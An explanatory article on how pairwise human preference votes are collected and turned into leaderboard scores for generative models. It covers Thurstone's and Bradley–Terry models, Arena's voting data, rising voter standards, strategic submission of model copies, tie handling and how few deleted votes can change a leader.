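# Preference-based evaluation of generative models and the distribution of human judgements

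## Evaluating generative models by asking people to choose

Preference-based evaluation measures generative models by showing people two outputs for the same request, called a prompt, and asking which is better. A generative model is a program trained on a large body of text, images or sound to produce new material of the same kind. Most of these programs choose their output partly at random, so sending the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers. To show developers and buyers which model is better, evaluators often turn many people's choices into one score per model and publish the ranked scores as a leaderboard. A popular leaderboard is Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its visitors compare images as well as text. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a visitor who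 enters a prompt, sees images from two models and picks one.

Some prompts have answers that an examiner can check, by comparing a sum with the right total or running code against tests. With a request for an essay, a picture of a harbour at dusk or advice about a difficult neighbour, many different answers would do, and people may reasonably want different things from them. Such requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 37,000 short English prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. They ended up with about 26,000 prompts that allow several good answers and about 9,000 that do not.

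One of their open-ended prompts was "Write a metaphor about time". Suppose one model answers "Time is a river that carries every boat at the same speed", and another answers "Time is a weaver who never shows the finished cloth". A reader can prefer either without making a mistake.

### Votes, ratings and utilities

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees both answers and says which is better, or calls a tie. If 100 people compare the two metaphors and 54 choose the river, 36 choose the weaver and 10 call a tie, the river's vote share is its fraction of the 90 decisive votes, or 60%. Some studies count a tie as half a win for each side, which would give the river 59%. *TRIG* (2026), a study of texture realism in generated images, does this. On a rating scale, each person instead gives each answer a number, say from 1 to 5.

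Ranking two answers takes only one vote count, but 30 models make 435 possible pairs. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes a popular approach, which uses the two-way choices to place each item on a single line and then ranks the items by position.

A vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter. An option's utility is how good it is for a given person, including how strongly they care. Suppose ten readers could report their utilities on a common ten-point scale. Six of them give the river 6 and the weaver 5. The other four find the river stale and give it 2, but give the weaver 8. The river wins the vote by six to four, yet its average utility is 4.4 and the weaver's is 6.2. These averages can't be worked out from the votes, and economists have long disputed whether different people's utilities fit on a common scale at all.

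A preference distribution is the spread of a population's judgements of the same options. For the vote on the metaphors, it is 54, 36 and 10. For ratings, it is the share of people who gave each number. Very different distributions of ratings can have the same average. The river has a mean rating of 3 whether every reader gives it a 3 or half give it a 1 and half give it a 5.

Unlike a vote, a rating records how good someone thinks an output is, but people use the numbers differently, so one reader's 4 is another reader's 3. In a small experiment reported in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions matched images. Comparisons took less time on average than direct ratings and produced more agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to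 judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Agreement measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between the experts' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgements. It is uncertain how far these results apply to the general public and chatbot answers. Higher agreement is also an improvement only if the disagreement it removes came from how people use the scale rather than from real differences in taste.

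Comparisons show only how options rank against each other, so when two metaphors are both bad, one still wins. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by using comparisons to rank the paintings, then using the ratings on which the experts agreed most to estimate how good the paintings were in absolute terms.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Psychologists studied judgements with no correct answer long before generative models existed. In earlier laboratory work on sensation, an experimenter asked which of two weights felt heavier and could check the answer by weighing both. Louis Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that when he taught these methods at the University of Chicago, he found it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* states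 that there is no objective criterion by which such a judgement could be correct, so the investigator has only the proportion of judgements that go the same way.

Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that a person who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions does not always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that each sample makes an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. These fluctuations reverse the choice often when the two typical values are close together and rarely when they are far apart. An investigator can therefore estimate how far apart two options are from how often one is chosen over the other, using the size of the fluctuations as the unit of distance.

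Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* gives an example in which 90% of judges consider crime A worse than crime B, and 55% consider B worse than C. The distance between A and B must then be much larger than the distance between B and C. On the bell curve that Thurstone assumed for the fluctuations, 90% corresponds to a distance of 1.28 and 55% to a distance of 0.13, so A is about ten times as far from B as B is from C.

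Thurstone tried the method on 266 students, who compared 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs. From the fitted values he calculated that 83% of the students would judge seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 points, and a few by 8 or 9. For one pair, 56% of the students judged homicide worse than rape, but rape received the higher scale value, because an offence's place on the scale depends on its comparisons with all the others. Thurstone allowed that this might be noise, but it is an early case of fitted scores ranking a pair differently from the direct vote.

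Applying the reasoning to a group was harder to justify. Thurstone's reasoning concerned one observer who repeats a judgement several hundred times, whereas each student had judged each pair once. He treated the 266 single judgements as if one person had made them all, which he called a "weak point in the argument". This approach works if opinions cluster around one typical value and extreme opinions are rare. In the paper on the law, Thurstone considered that assumption safe for handwriting as long as the group "is not split in some curious way".

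Thurstone later took a different view of food, writing that one can hardly assume that the values people put on artichokes or oysters follow a bell curve. He proposed that each person repeat their judgements, so that the investigator could first measure how inconsistent that person is and then look at how the values differ between people. He considered it "a question of fact" whether those values form one hump or two.

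In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model, which many leaderboards now fit to their votes. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommends comparisons for experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available", such as tests of taste or smell. He adds that Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the model for chess in 1929, and that in practice it gives results very similar to those of Thurstone's model.

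Both models give each item one number, which measures a single quality. Thurstone made this a basic postulate of measurement in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* (1929). *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) follows it. In that study, more than 2,500 people made 15,600 choices between short music clips. Half of the questions asked which clip the listener preferred, and half asked which clip better fitted a description. Each of the 12 music models received one score for preference and another for fit to the description.

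### Three meanings of "distribution"

Work on evaluation uses the word "distribution" for three different things, and mixing them up leads to false conclusions about agreement.

Sampling uncertainty is the range of values a score could plausibly have, given the small number of votes. *TRIG* uses 4,800 comparisons from 24 sessions and calculates its intervals by recomputing the win rates on random resamples of those comparisons. Two sets of real images clearly ranked highest. The intervals of the eight image generators overlapped, so their order was uncertain.

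The preference distribution, by contrast, describes the people judging. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. The judges often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were split almost evenly among all the options. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) contains both kinds of result. It gives a 95% interval for the score of each of 28 language models and separately reports that preferences differ between demographic groups.

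A model's output distribution describes the variety of what it produces. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to the prompt about time from each of 25 models, and the 1,250 metaphors formed two main clusters, a large one around the river and a smaller one around the weaver. This clustering is a property of the models' output and doesn't depend on anyone's votes. Voters could easily miss it, because a model that gave the same river metaphor every time would look no worse in any single comparison. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) likewise distinguishes measures that compare whole distributions of text from preference judgements, which take samples one at a time.

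Only the preference distribution matters for studying disagreement, and the easiest mistake is to confuse it with sampling uncertainty. Suppose that 60% of all readers with a preference favour the river, and that the voters are a random sample of those readers. The standard error of the observed vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of decisive votes. In about 95% of samples, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share.

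| Decisive votes | Range that holds 95% of observed vote shares | Division among readers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 60 to 40 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 60 to 40 |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | 60 to 40 |

A hundred times as many votes make the interval ten times narrower. The share of people who prefer the weaver stays about the same, so the sample now contains about 4,000 of them instead of 40. A narrow interval on a leaderboard is therefore evidence that many people voted, but not that they agreed.

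Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes a small example, which Bradley reprints, of how pooling judgements can hide differences between people. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each taster judged each diet in ten comparisons. The first taster chose diet 1 once and the other two diets seven times each. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. Pooled, the diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a test on those totals shows no sign that diet matters. A test that treats the tasters separately shows a difference between them larger than chance would readily produce. More tastings by the same two people would make the pooled scores more precise but no closer to either person's taste.

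With two judges, a report can show both sets of results side by side. A leaderboard has too many voters for that, so it gives a single ranking, which is attractive because it is simple. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that such a ranking can systematically misrepresent users who want fundamentally different things from a model. What can we learn about a population from one score per model when its members disagree?

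## How pairwise votes are collected and what affects them

Leaderboard scores depend on how good the models are, but also on who asks the questions, which models answer them and what verdicts voters can give. Most of the evidence about these effects comes from Arena, which publishes part of its voting data.

### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two models answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes Arena's 2023 and 2024 ballot, which had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a voter can't favour a model for its reputation. Visitors can also choose which two models to compare, but those votes don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

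A visitor can send more prompts before voting. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the same two models keep answering until the visitor votes, and then the site draws new ones.

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a large business. In a June 2026 post, *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported a total of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with more than 10 million visitors a month. These are the company's own figures. They give about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, but this ratio doesn't measure how often people vote when they can, because the site also offers chats with a single model, which have no vote buttons.

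Voting is free, and Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the companies that use these evaluations to improve their models, according to a press release from LMArena (2026). By June 2026 sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, although Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this income depends on usage and is not recurring. The company's value nearly doubled between January 2026 and its next funding round, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Arena therefore ranks some of its own customers. This is a good reason to examine the rules that affect their scores, though it isn't evidence that Arena favours them.

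### Prompts, pairs and ballots

On Arena, the voters write the prompts, so a laboratory can't prepare for them as it could for a fixed list. The mix of prompts also changes as the visitors change. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian could have gained on its rivals over those months without changing.

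Each Arena voter judges answers to their own prompt. Jiang and colleagues instead showed the same two answers to 25 people, so any split in the votes reflected disagreement between people. If one model wins 60% of its Arena votes against another, most people may prefer its style, or it may be better at 60% of the things people ask for.

Many prompts on Arena repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, the company where many of them work. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% in an average month, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Arena estimates that around 70% of prompts each month are new, and concludes that developers can't prepare a model for the prompts it will receive.

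Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena's data improves a model's results on Arena-like prompts. They trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of the training material came from Arena, then compared each with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second version did slightly worse than the first on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Arena replied that a language model had judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but the experiment is still evidence that a developer with plenty of Arena data can improve a model's results on Arena-like prompts without making the model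 better in general.

Arena also has to choose which models to pair. The 243 models that Singh and colleagues audited would make 29,403 pairs, far too many for the site to collect many votes on each. Arena shows the best models more often, which it says improves visitors' experience. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A model that appears more often gets a precise score sooner, and its developer sees more user prompts. A model's raw win rate also depends on how strong its opponents were, which is one reason to use a statistical model that adjusts for this.

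Even on a busy site like Arena, a typical pair of models has only tens to hundreds of votes, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the top model beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. With 100 decisive votes on that pair, the observed share would usually fall between 48% and 68%, so the model in 20th place could come out ahead. The ranking therefore relies heavily on how both models do against other models.

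Indirect comparisons, made through shared opponents, become less reliable when Arena stops showing some models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated the effect with four invented models and prompts that gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D was removed halfway through, B kept its earlier wins and never faced D on the task where D was stronger. The final ranking differed from the one produced when D stayed to the end. Because Singh and colleagues chose the win rates, the simulation shows how retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's. Arena has since promised to mark retired models clearly.

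The length of the conversation affects what a voter can notice. About 86% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied came after a single prompt and answer. Those voters could judge the first reply, but not whether a model would lose track of the conversation ten messages later. Voters who have a longer exchange see more of what a model does, but their votes don't show which answer decided the vote.

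Finally, a site has to decide what voters can do when neither answer is clearly better. Of the 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner. Without these two options, those voters would have had to choose an answer or leave. If they chose at random, the vote shares would move towards 50%, and indifference would look the same as an even split between people with firm, opposite preferences.

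Some ballots collect more detail. NVIDIA offers an evaluation tool in which people can strongly prefer A, prefer A, call a tie, prefer B or strongly prefer B, and can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match. The grades give some idea of how much the choice matters, though people may use them differently, as they do with ratings. The extra detail is easy to lose when model ratings are calculated. Chen and colleagues counted both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, so two excellent answers had the same effect on the scores as two useless ones.

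### Rising standards for unchanged models

A voter who chooses "both are bad" is comparing each answer with a standard of what is acceptable, not with the other answer. Chen and colleagues describe this standard as a threshold. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below it, and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a reader gives the river metaphor a quality of 6 and the weaver a 5. The reader votes for the river if their threshold is 4 and "both are bad" if it is 7, though they think the river is better in either case.

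Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The company may have changed the model, or the users may have come to expect more. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues used votes on models that had not changed. Some were dated versions that a company had published as fixed, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314. Others had openly published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which stay the same once downloaded. The sample contained 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of these models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

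For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes that favoured one answer over the other, while the share of ties stayed about the same.

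The comparative verdicts were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points in total, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The 95% interval for its total change ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and the same early models kept meeting. The evidence for stable comparisons therefore comes mainly from 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes in the sample. Because the share is pooled across model pairs, opposite changes in individual pairs could also cancel out.

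Chen and colleagues then considered other reasons people might reject more answers. For each one, they repeated the calculation on votes where it should matter less or not at all.

| Possible explanation | Votes or comparison used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts became harder | Easy English prompts with one answer each | 1.30 points |
| Companies changed how they ran the models | Pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 points |
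| Arena changed its voting page | Changes within the periods between page updates | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
| Harsher voters replaced lenient ones | The same voter at different times | 1.90 points |

The public data omit the text of the prompts but include each prompt's language and length, and labels for seven features such as complexity and creativity. A language model applied these labels to all the prompts using the same criteria. Adjusting for language, the labels and the presence of code or mathematics reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. Prompts could still have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. Under one standard set of assumptions, these unmeasured differences would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend.

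Chen and colleagues used the dates of 56 changes to the voting page's code. The share of "both are bad" votes jumped no more around the 11 largest changes than around dates with no major change.

To test for voter turnover, they followed 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month. The same identifiers became harsher with time, even when they judged the same pair of models again, which turnover can't explain. Newcomers also became harsher, with the first recorded vote 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that a person arrived. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may cover a household or an office, but the two results agree, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to turnover.

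The models shown to Arena visitors improved a great deal over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose from 19.4% to 20.6%, so that share alone does not reveal the improvement.

The drift is similar across models, so an evaluator can correct for it. For each model, Chen and colleagues used only pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted that amount from the model's results. Across 18 models with plenty of votes, this correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A site that measures whether answers are acceptable should therefore keep collecting votes on some unchanged models.

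The data don't include what other AI systems the voters had used, so exposure to better models elsewhere is a plausible but unproven explanation for their harsher votes. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws without raising their standards. The data end in August 2024, and it is unknown whether voters have kept getting harsher since then.

### Choosing which models enter

Laboratories can also affect the results through the models they submit. Arena lets them test unreleased models under codenames, and had counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025. If a laboratory releases one of these models and it meets Arena's requirements, Arena adds the model's score to the public leaderboard under its real name. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none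 from academic laboratories.

Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest-scoring one can raise the published score, because that version may be better than the others or may have been lucky in its votes. If Rᵢ is the score that version i receives, the expected highest score, E[max(R₁, …, Rₙ)], is greater than the expected score of any one version, even when all n versions are equally good. The published score is then too high on average.

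Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a 17-point gap means an expected vote split of about 52% to 48%. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models in between, though some of that gap may have been a real difference in quality.

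Arena replied that the intervals around the two identical copies overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. That is true, and choosing the higher-scoring copy would therefore mislead, because only luck separated the scores. A careful reader would notice the overlap, but Hays and colleagues note that Arena's ranking did not allow ties in early 2026, so each model still had its own rank.

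The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

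Eleven points would turn an even contest into about 51.6% to 48.4%. Hays and colleagues report that the first-placed model has a 58% win rate against the 20th, which is a gap of only about 56 points. If the models between them were evenly spaced, 11 points would move a model three or four places. Arena's estimate is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument. The effect on the score is small and fades, but it can matter to a laboratory that wants to announce a high rank on launch day.

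A version that did well by chance in private testing keeps that advantage only if its published score includes votes from the test. Hays and colleagues agree with Arena that discarding those votes and starting again with new ones would remove the advantage. At the time, however, Arena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. It promised to label scores as provisional until another 2,000 votes had come in after release, but only when a laboratory had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

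New votes remove the luck, but a laboratory that tries 27 versions can still release the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected to the site's first response, which stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. He argued that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the system and withholds useful information about how well they are doing. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to a few private models at once, for example three.

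Arena also denied favouring large companies. It pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit several models if there is capacity, and that it had tested nine models for Cohere in early 2025. Both parties have a stake, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena sells services to laboratories.

One disagreement between Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* is mostly about the definition of an open model. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. In the paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and models with only their weights published account for another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's number.

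Companies can also gain from luck without private testing. Hays and colleagues analysed a site where all submitted models and their scores are public. They assumed that all voters have the same tastes, so enough votes would produce one correct ranking. Even then, a company could improve its chance of coming first by entering copies of the same model, because each copy receives its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, there are 14 models and its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

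A copy also competes with the other models, including the original, which can change their scores. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and votes, the extra chance outweighs this effect, provided that the company's model could realistically come first but is not certain to. They then ran simulations that treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Adding one copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as the one for coding.

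They propose making each company rank its own models in advance. The site would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the company's models ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,052 and copy 2 scores 1,069, both end up with 1,052. If copy 1 scores 1,069, it keeps that score. The company's best result is always copy 1's score, so entering a second copy doesn't give it another chance at a higher one.

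This correction, which relies on a company's ranking of its own models, works less well when the company cares about several leaderboards. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and mainly wants to lead the ranking of open models. If it correctly ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model would also lower the open model's score, so the company would have a reason to give the wrong order. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, or ignoring a company's own ranking once there are enough votes to tell its models apart.

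## How votes become one score, and where one score fails

Arena has votes on thousands of pairs of models, but many of these pairs have few votes, and other pairs have none. A leaderboard still has to rank every model. The usual solution is to give each model one score and use the difference between two models' scores to predict how they would do against each other.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

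In the Bradley–Terry model, each language model i has a positive strength γᵢ. Its chance of winning a vote against model j is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should therefore win three votes out of four against a model with strength 1. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the strength, sᵢ = ln γᵢ, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. This logarithm is the Bradley–Terry score, and it puts the formula in another form:

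P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds is sᵢ − sⱼ.

Suppose A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 2.33 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. Differences between scores add up, so odds multiply. The formula therefore implies odds of 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 to 1 for A over C, or 78% of the vote.

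Most leaderboards scale the scores so that a 400-point gap between two models corresponds to odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring model wins a vote. In general, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(odds).

| Comparison | Odds | Difference in Bradley–Terry score | Gap on the 400-point scale | Expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.33 | 0.85 | 147 | 70% |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.41 | 70 | 60% |
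| A over C | 3.5 | 1.25 | 218 | 78% |

Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any of the predictions, so a score of 1,300 is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. Arena fixed its scale by assigning 1,114 points to Mixtral 8x7B, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

### Fitting the scores to the votes

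Real votes rarely agree so neatly. Suppose voters now compare A with C, and A wins by 65 to 35 instead of the predicted 78 to 22. No three scores can reproduce all three results, so the evaluator chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of votes for i over j, the probability of all the votes together, called the likelihood, is

L = ∏ P(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ

where the product includes each pair in both directions. The example contributes P(A beats B)⁷⁰ × P(B beats A)³⁰, and so on for the other two pairs.

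A computer finds the best scores by trial and correction. If it starts with equal scores, it predicts that each model will win 100 of its 200 votes. A actually won 135, B 90 and C 75, so the program raises A's score, lowers the others and recalculates. It stops when every model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. The final scores predict vote shares of about 65% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 70% for A over C. These shares give each model the right total, but each is about five percentage points away from the actual share for that pair.

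Fang and colleagues point out that the method can put two models on the same scale only if a chain of votes connects them. It also fails for a model that has won every vote, because a higher score would always fit its record better.

The 400-point scale comes from the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Arena's scores look like Elo ratings, but the calculation is different. An Elo rating changes after every game:

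new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, so it loses more points in the second game than it gained in the first. B finishes about three points ahead, whereas A would have finished ahead if B had won first.

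A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter, and it would give A and B the same score. Arena first used Elo updates, then switched to Bradley–Terry because its scores are better statistical estimates, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Elo's emphasis on recent games makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A published version of a language model does not normally change, so there is less reason to discount older results. The disadvantage is that old votes keep their full weight even after the mix of prompts has changed.

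### Ties, length and formatting

The formula doesn't account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena therefore enters each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie counts as half a win for each side. They add that Arena has also suggested leaving ties out.

In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson proposed giving ties their own probability. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set out his version in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*:

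P(i wins) = γᵢ / D

P(j wins) = γⱼ / D

P(tie) = ν√(γᵢγⱼ) / D

where D = γᵢ + γⱼ + ν√(γᵢγⱼ)

The number ν describes how readily voters call a tie. If ν is 0.5, two equally strong models tie in 20% of votes. With odds of 3.5 to 1, as for A and C in the first example, A wins 64% of the votes, C wins 18% and 17% are ties. The odds among the decisive votes are still 3.5 to 1, so A wins 78% of them. If the evaluator counts ties as half wins instead, A's share falls to 73%, and its lead over C shrinks from 218 points to about 173. A published gap of 173 points could therefore mean different things on two leaderboards that count ties differently.

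A single value of ν for all models predicts ties poorly. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these formulas to 1.37 million Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single ν, the predictions of ties had errors of more than 10%. Letting the tendency to tie differ between models cut these errors by a factor of about 100. The choice of formula hardly changed the order at the top of the leaderboard but affected the ranks of weaker models more. Modelling ties better therefore helps mainly to predict votes, and less to decide which model comes first.

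Voters may also favour an answer because it is long or has neat headings. An evaluator can add these features to the formula:

ln(odds of i over j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting)

The computer estimates β₁, β₂ and the scores together from the votes. Sports statisticians use the same method to account for home advantage. Arena introduced its version, called style control, in August 2024 (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*).

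Suppose A's answers are typically one unit longer than B's, and β₁ is 0.3. The extra length multiplies A's odds of winning by e^0.3, or 1.35, so A would win about 57% of votes even if the models were equally good. If A wins 57%, a plain fit puts it 52 points ahead of B, while the adjusted fit gives both the same score.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why people choose longer answers. The adjustment takes away credit that A deserves if its longer answers are more complete, but corrects a distortion if the extra length is padding. The votes alone can't show which is the case. A good fit to the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't show that the scores are free of such effects either. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a consistent preference for some models' formatting can fit the formula perfectly, in which case the scores combine the models' quality with their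 formatting.

### Confidence intervals and a handful of votes

Leaderboards usually calculate the uncertainty of a score by resampling. A program draws votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It refits the scores to this new set, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's scores.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a simpler approximation for the standard error of a model's score. They add up n × p × (1 − p) over the model's opponents, where n is the number of votes against an opponent and p is the predicted chance of winning. The standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum. A model with 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents would have an interval of about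 22 points on either side of its score, and one with 10,000 votes about 7. In January 2026, only about 56 points separated first place from 20th, so 1,000 votes would give little information about a model's exact rank. Votes with a predictable result also add less information. A vote with an expected split of 95 to 5 adds about a fifth as much as a vote between equals.

These intervals show how much the scores would vary if Arena drew another random sample of similar votes. Huang and colleagues asked whether a ranking depends on a few votes. They used a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Trying every combination of deletions would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. They then deleted the votes with the largest effect and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

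Deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five. Neither result came from a shortage of votes on the top models, since one of the two GPT-4 versions was in more comparisons than any other model in the set.

In the two deleted votes, the same version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry fit, because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted result. Losing a vote that the model had a 95% chance of winning pulls almost twice as hard as losing to an equal. A language model used to review the two votes labelled them untypical of what most users would prefer, but the voters may have wanted something unusual, so the votes aren't necessarily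 mistakes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different search, which could also reverse votes.

| Votes | Size of set | Deletions that changed the leader (Huang) | Deletions that changed the leader (Oyarhoseini) | Reversals that changed the leader (Oyarhoseini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, language models as judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
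| Arena, questions about images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both searches are approximate, so each finds a number of deletions that changes the leader, but it may not be the smallest. For web development, one search found 179 deletions and the other only 18. The leader was much harder to change in the human votes from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and careful questions may explain this. MT-bench also covers only six models, so larger gaps between them could also explain it.

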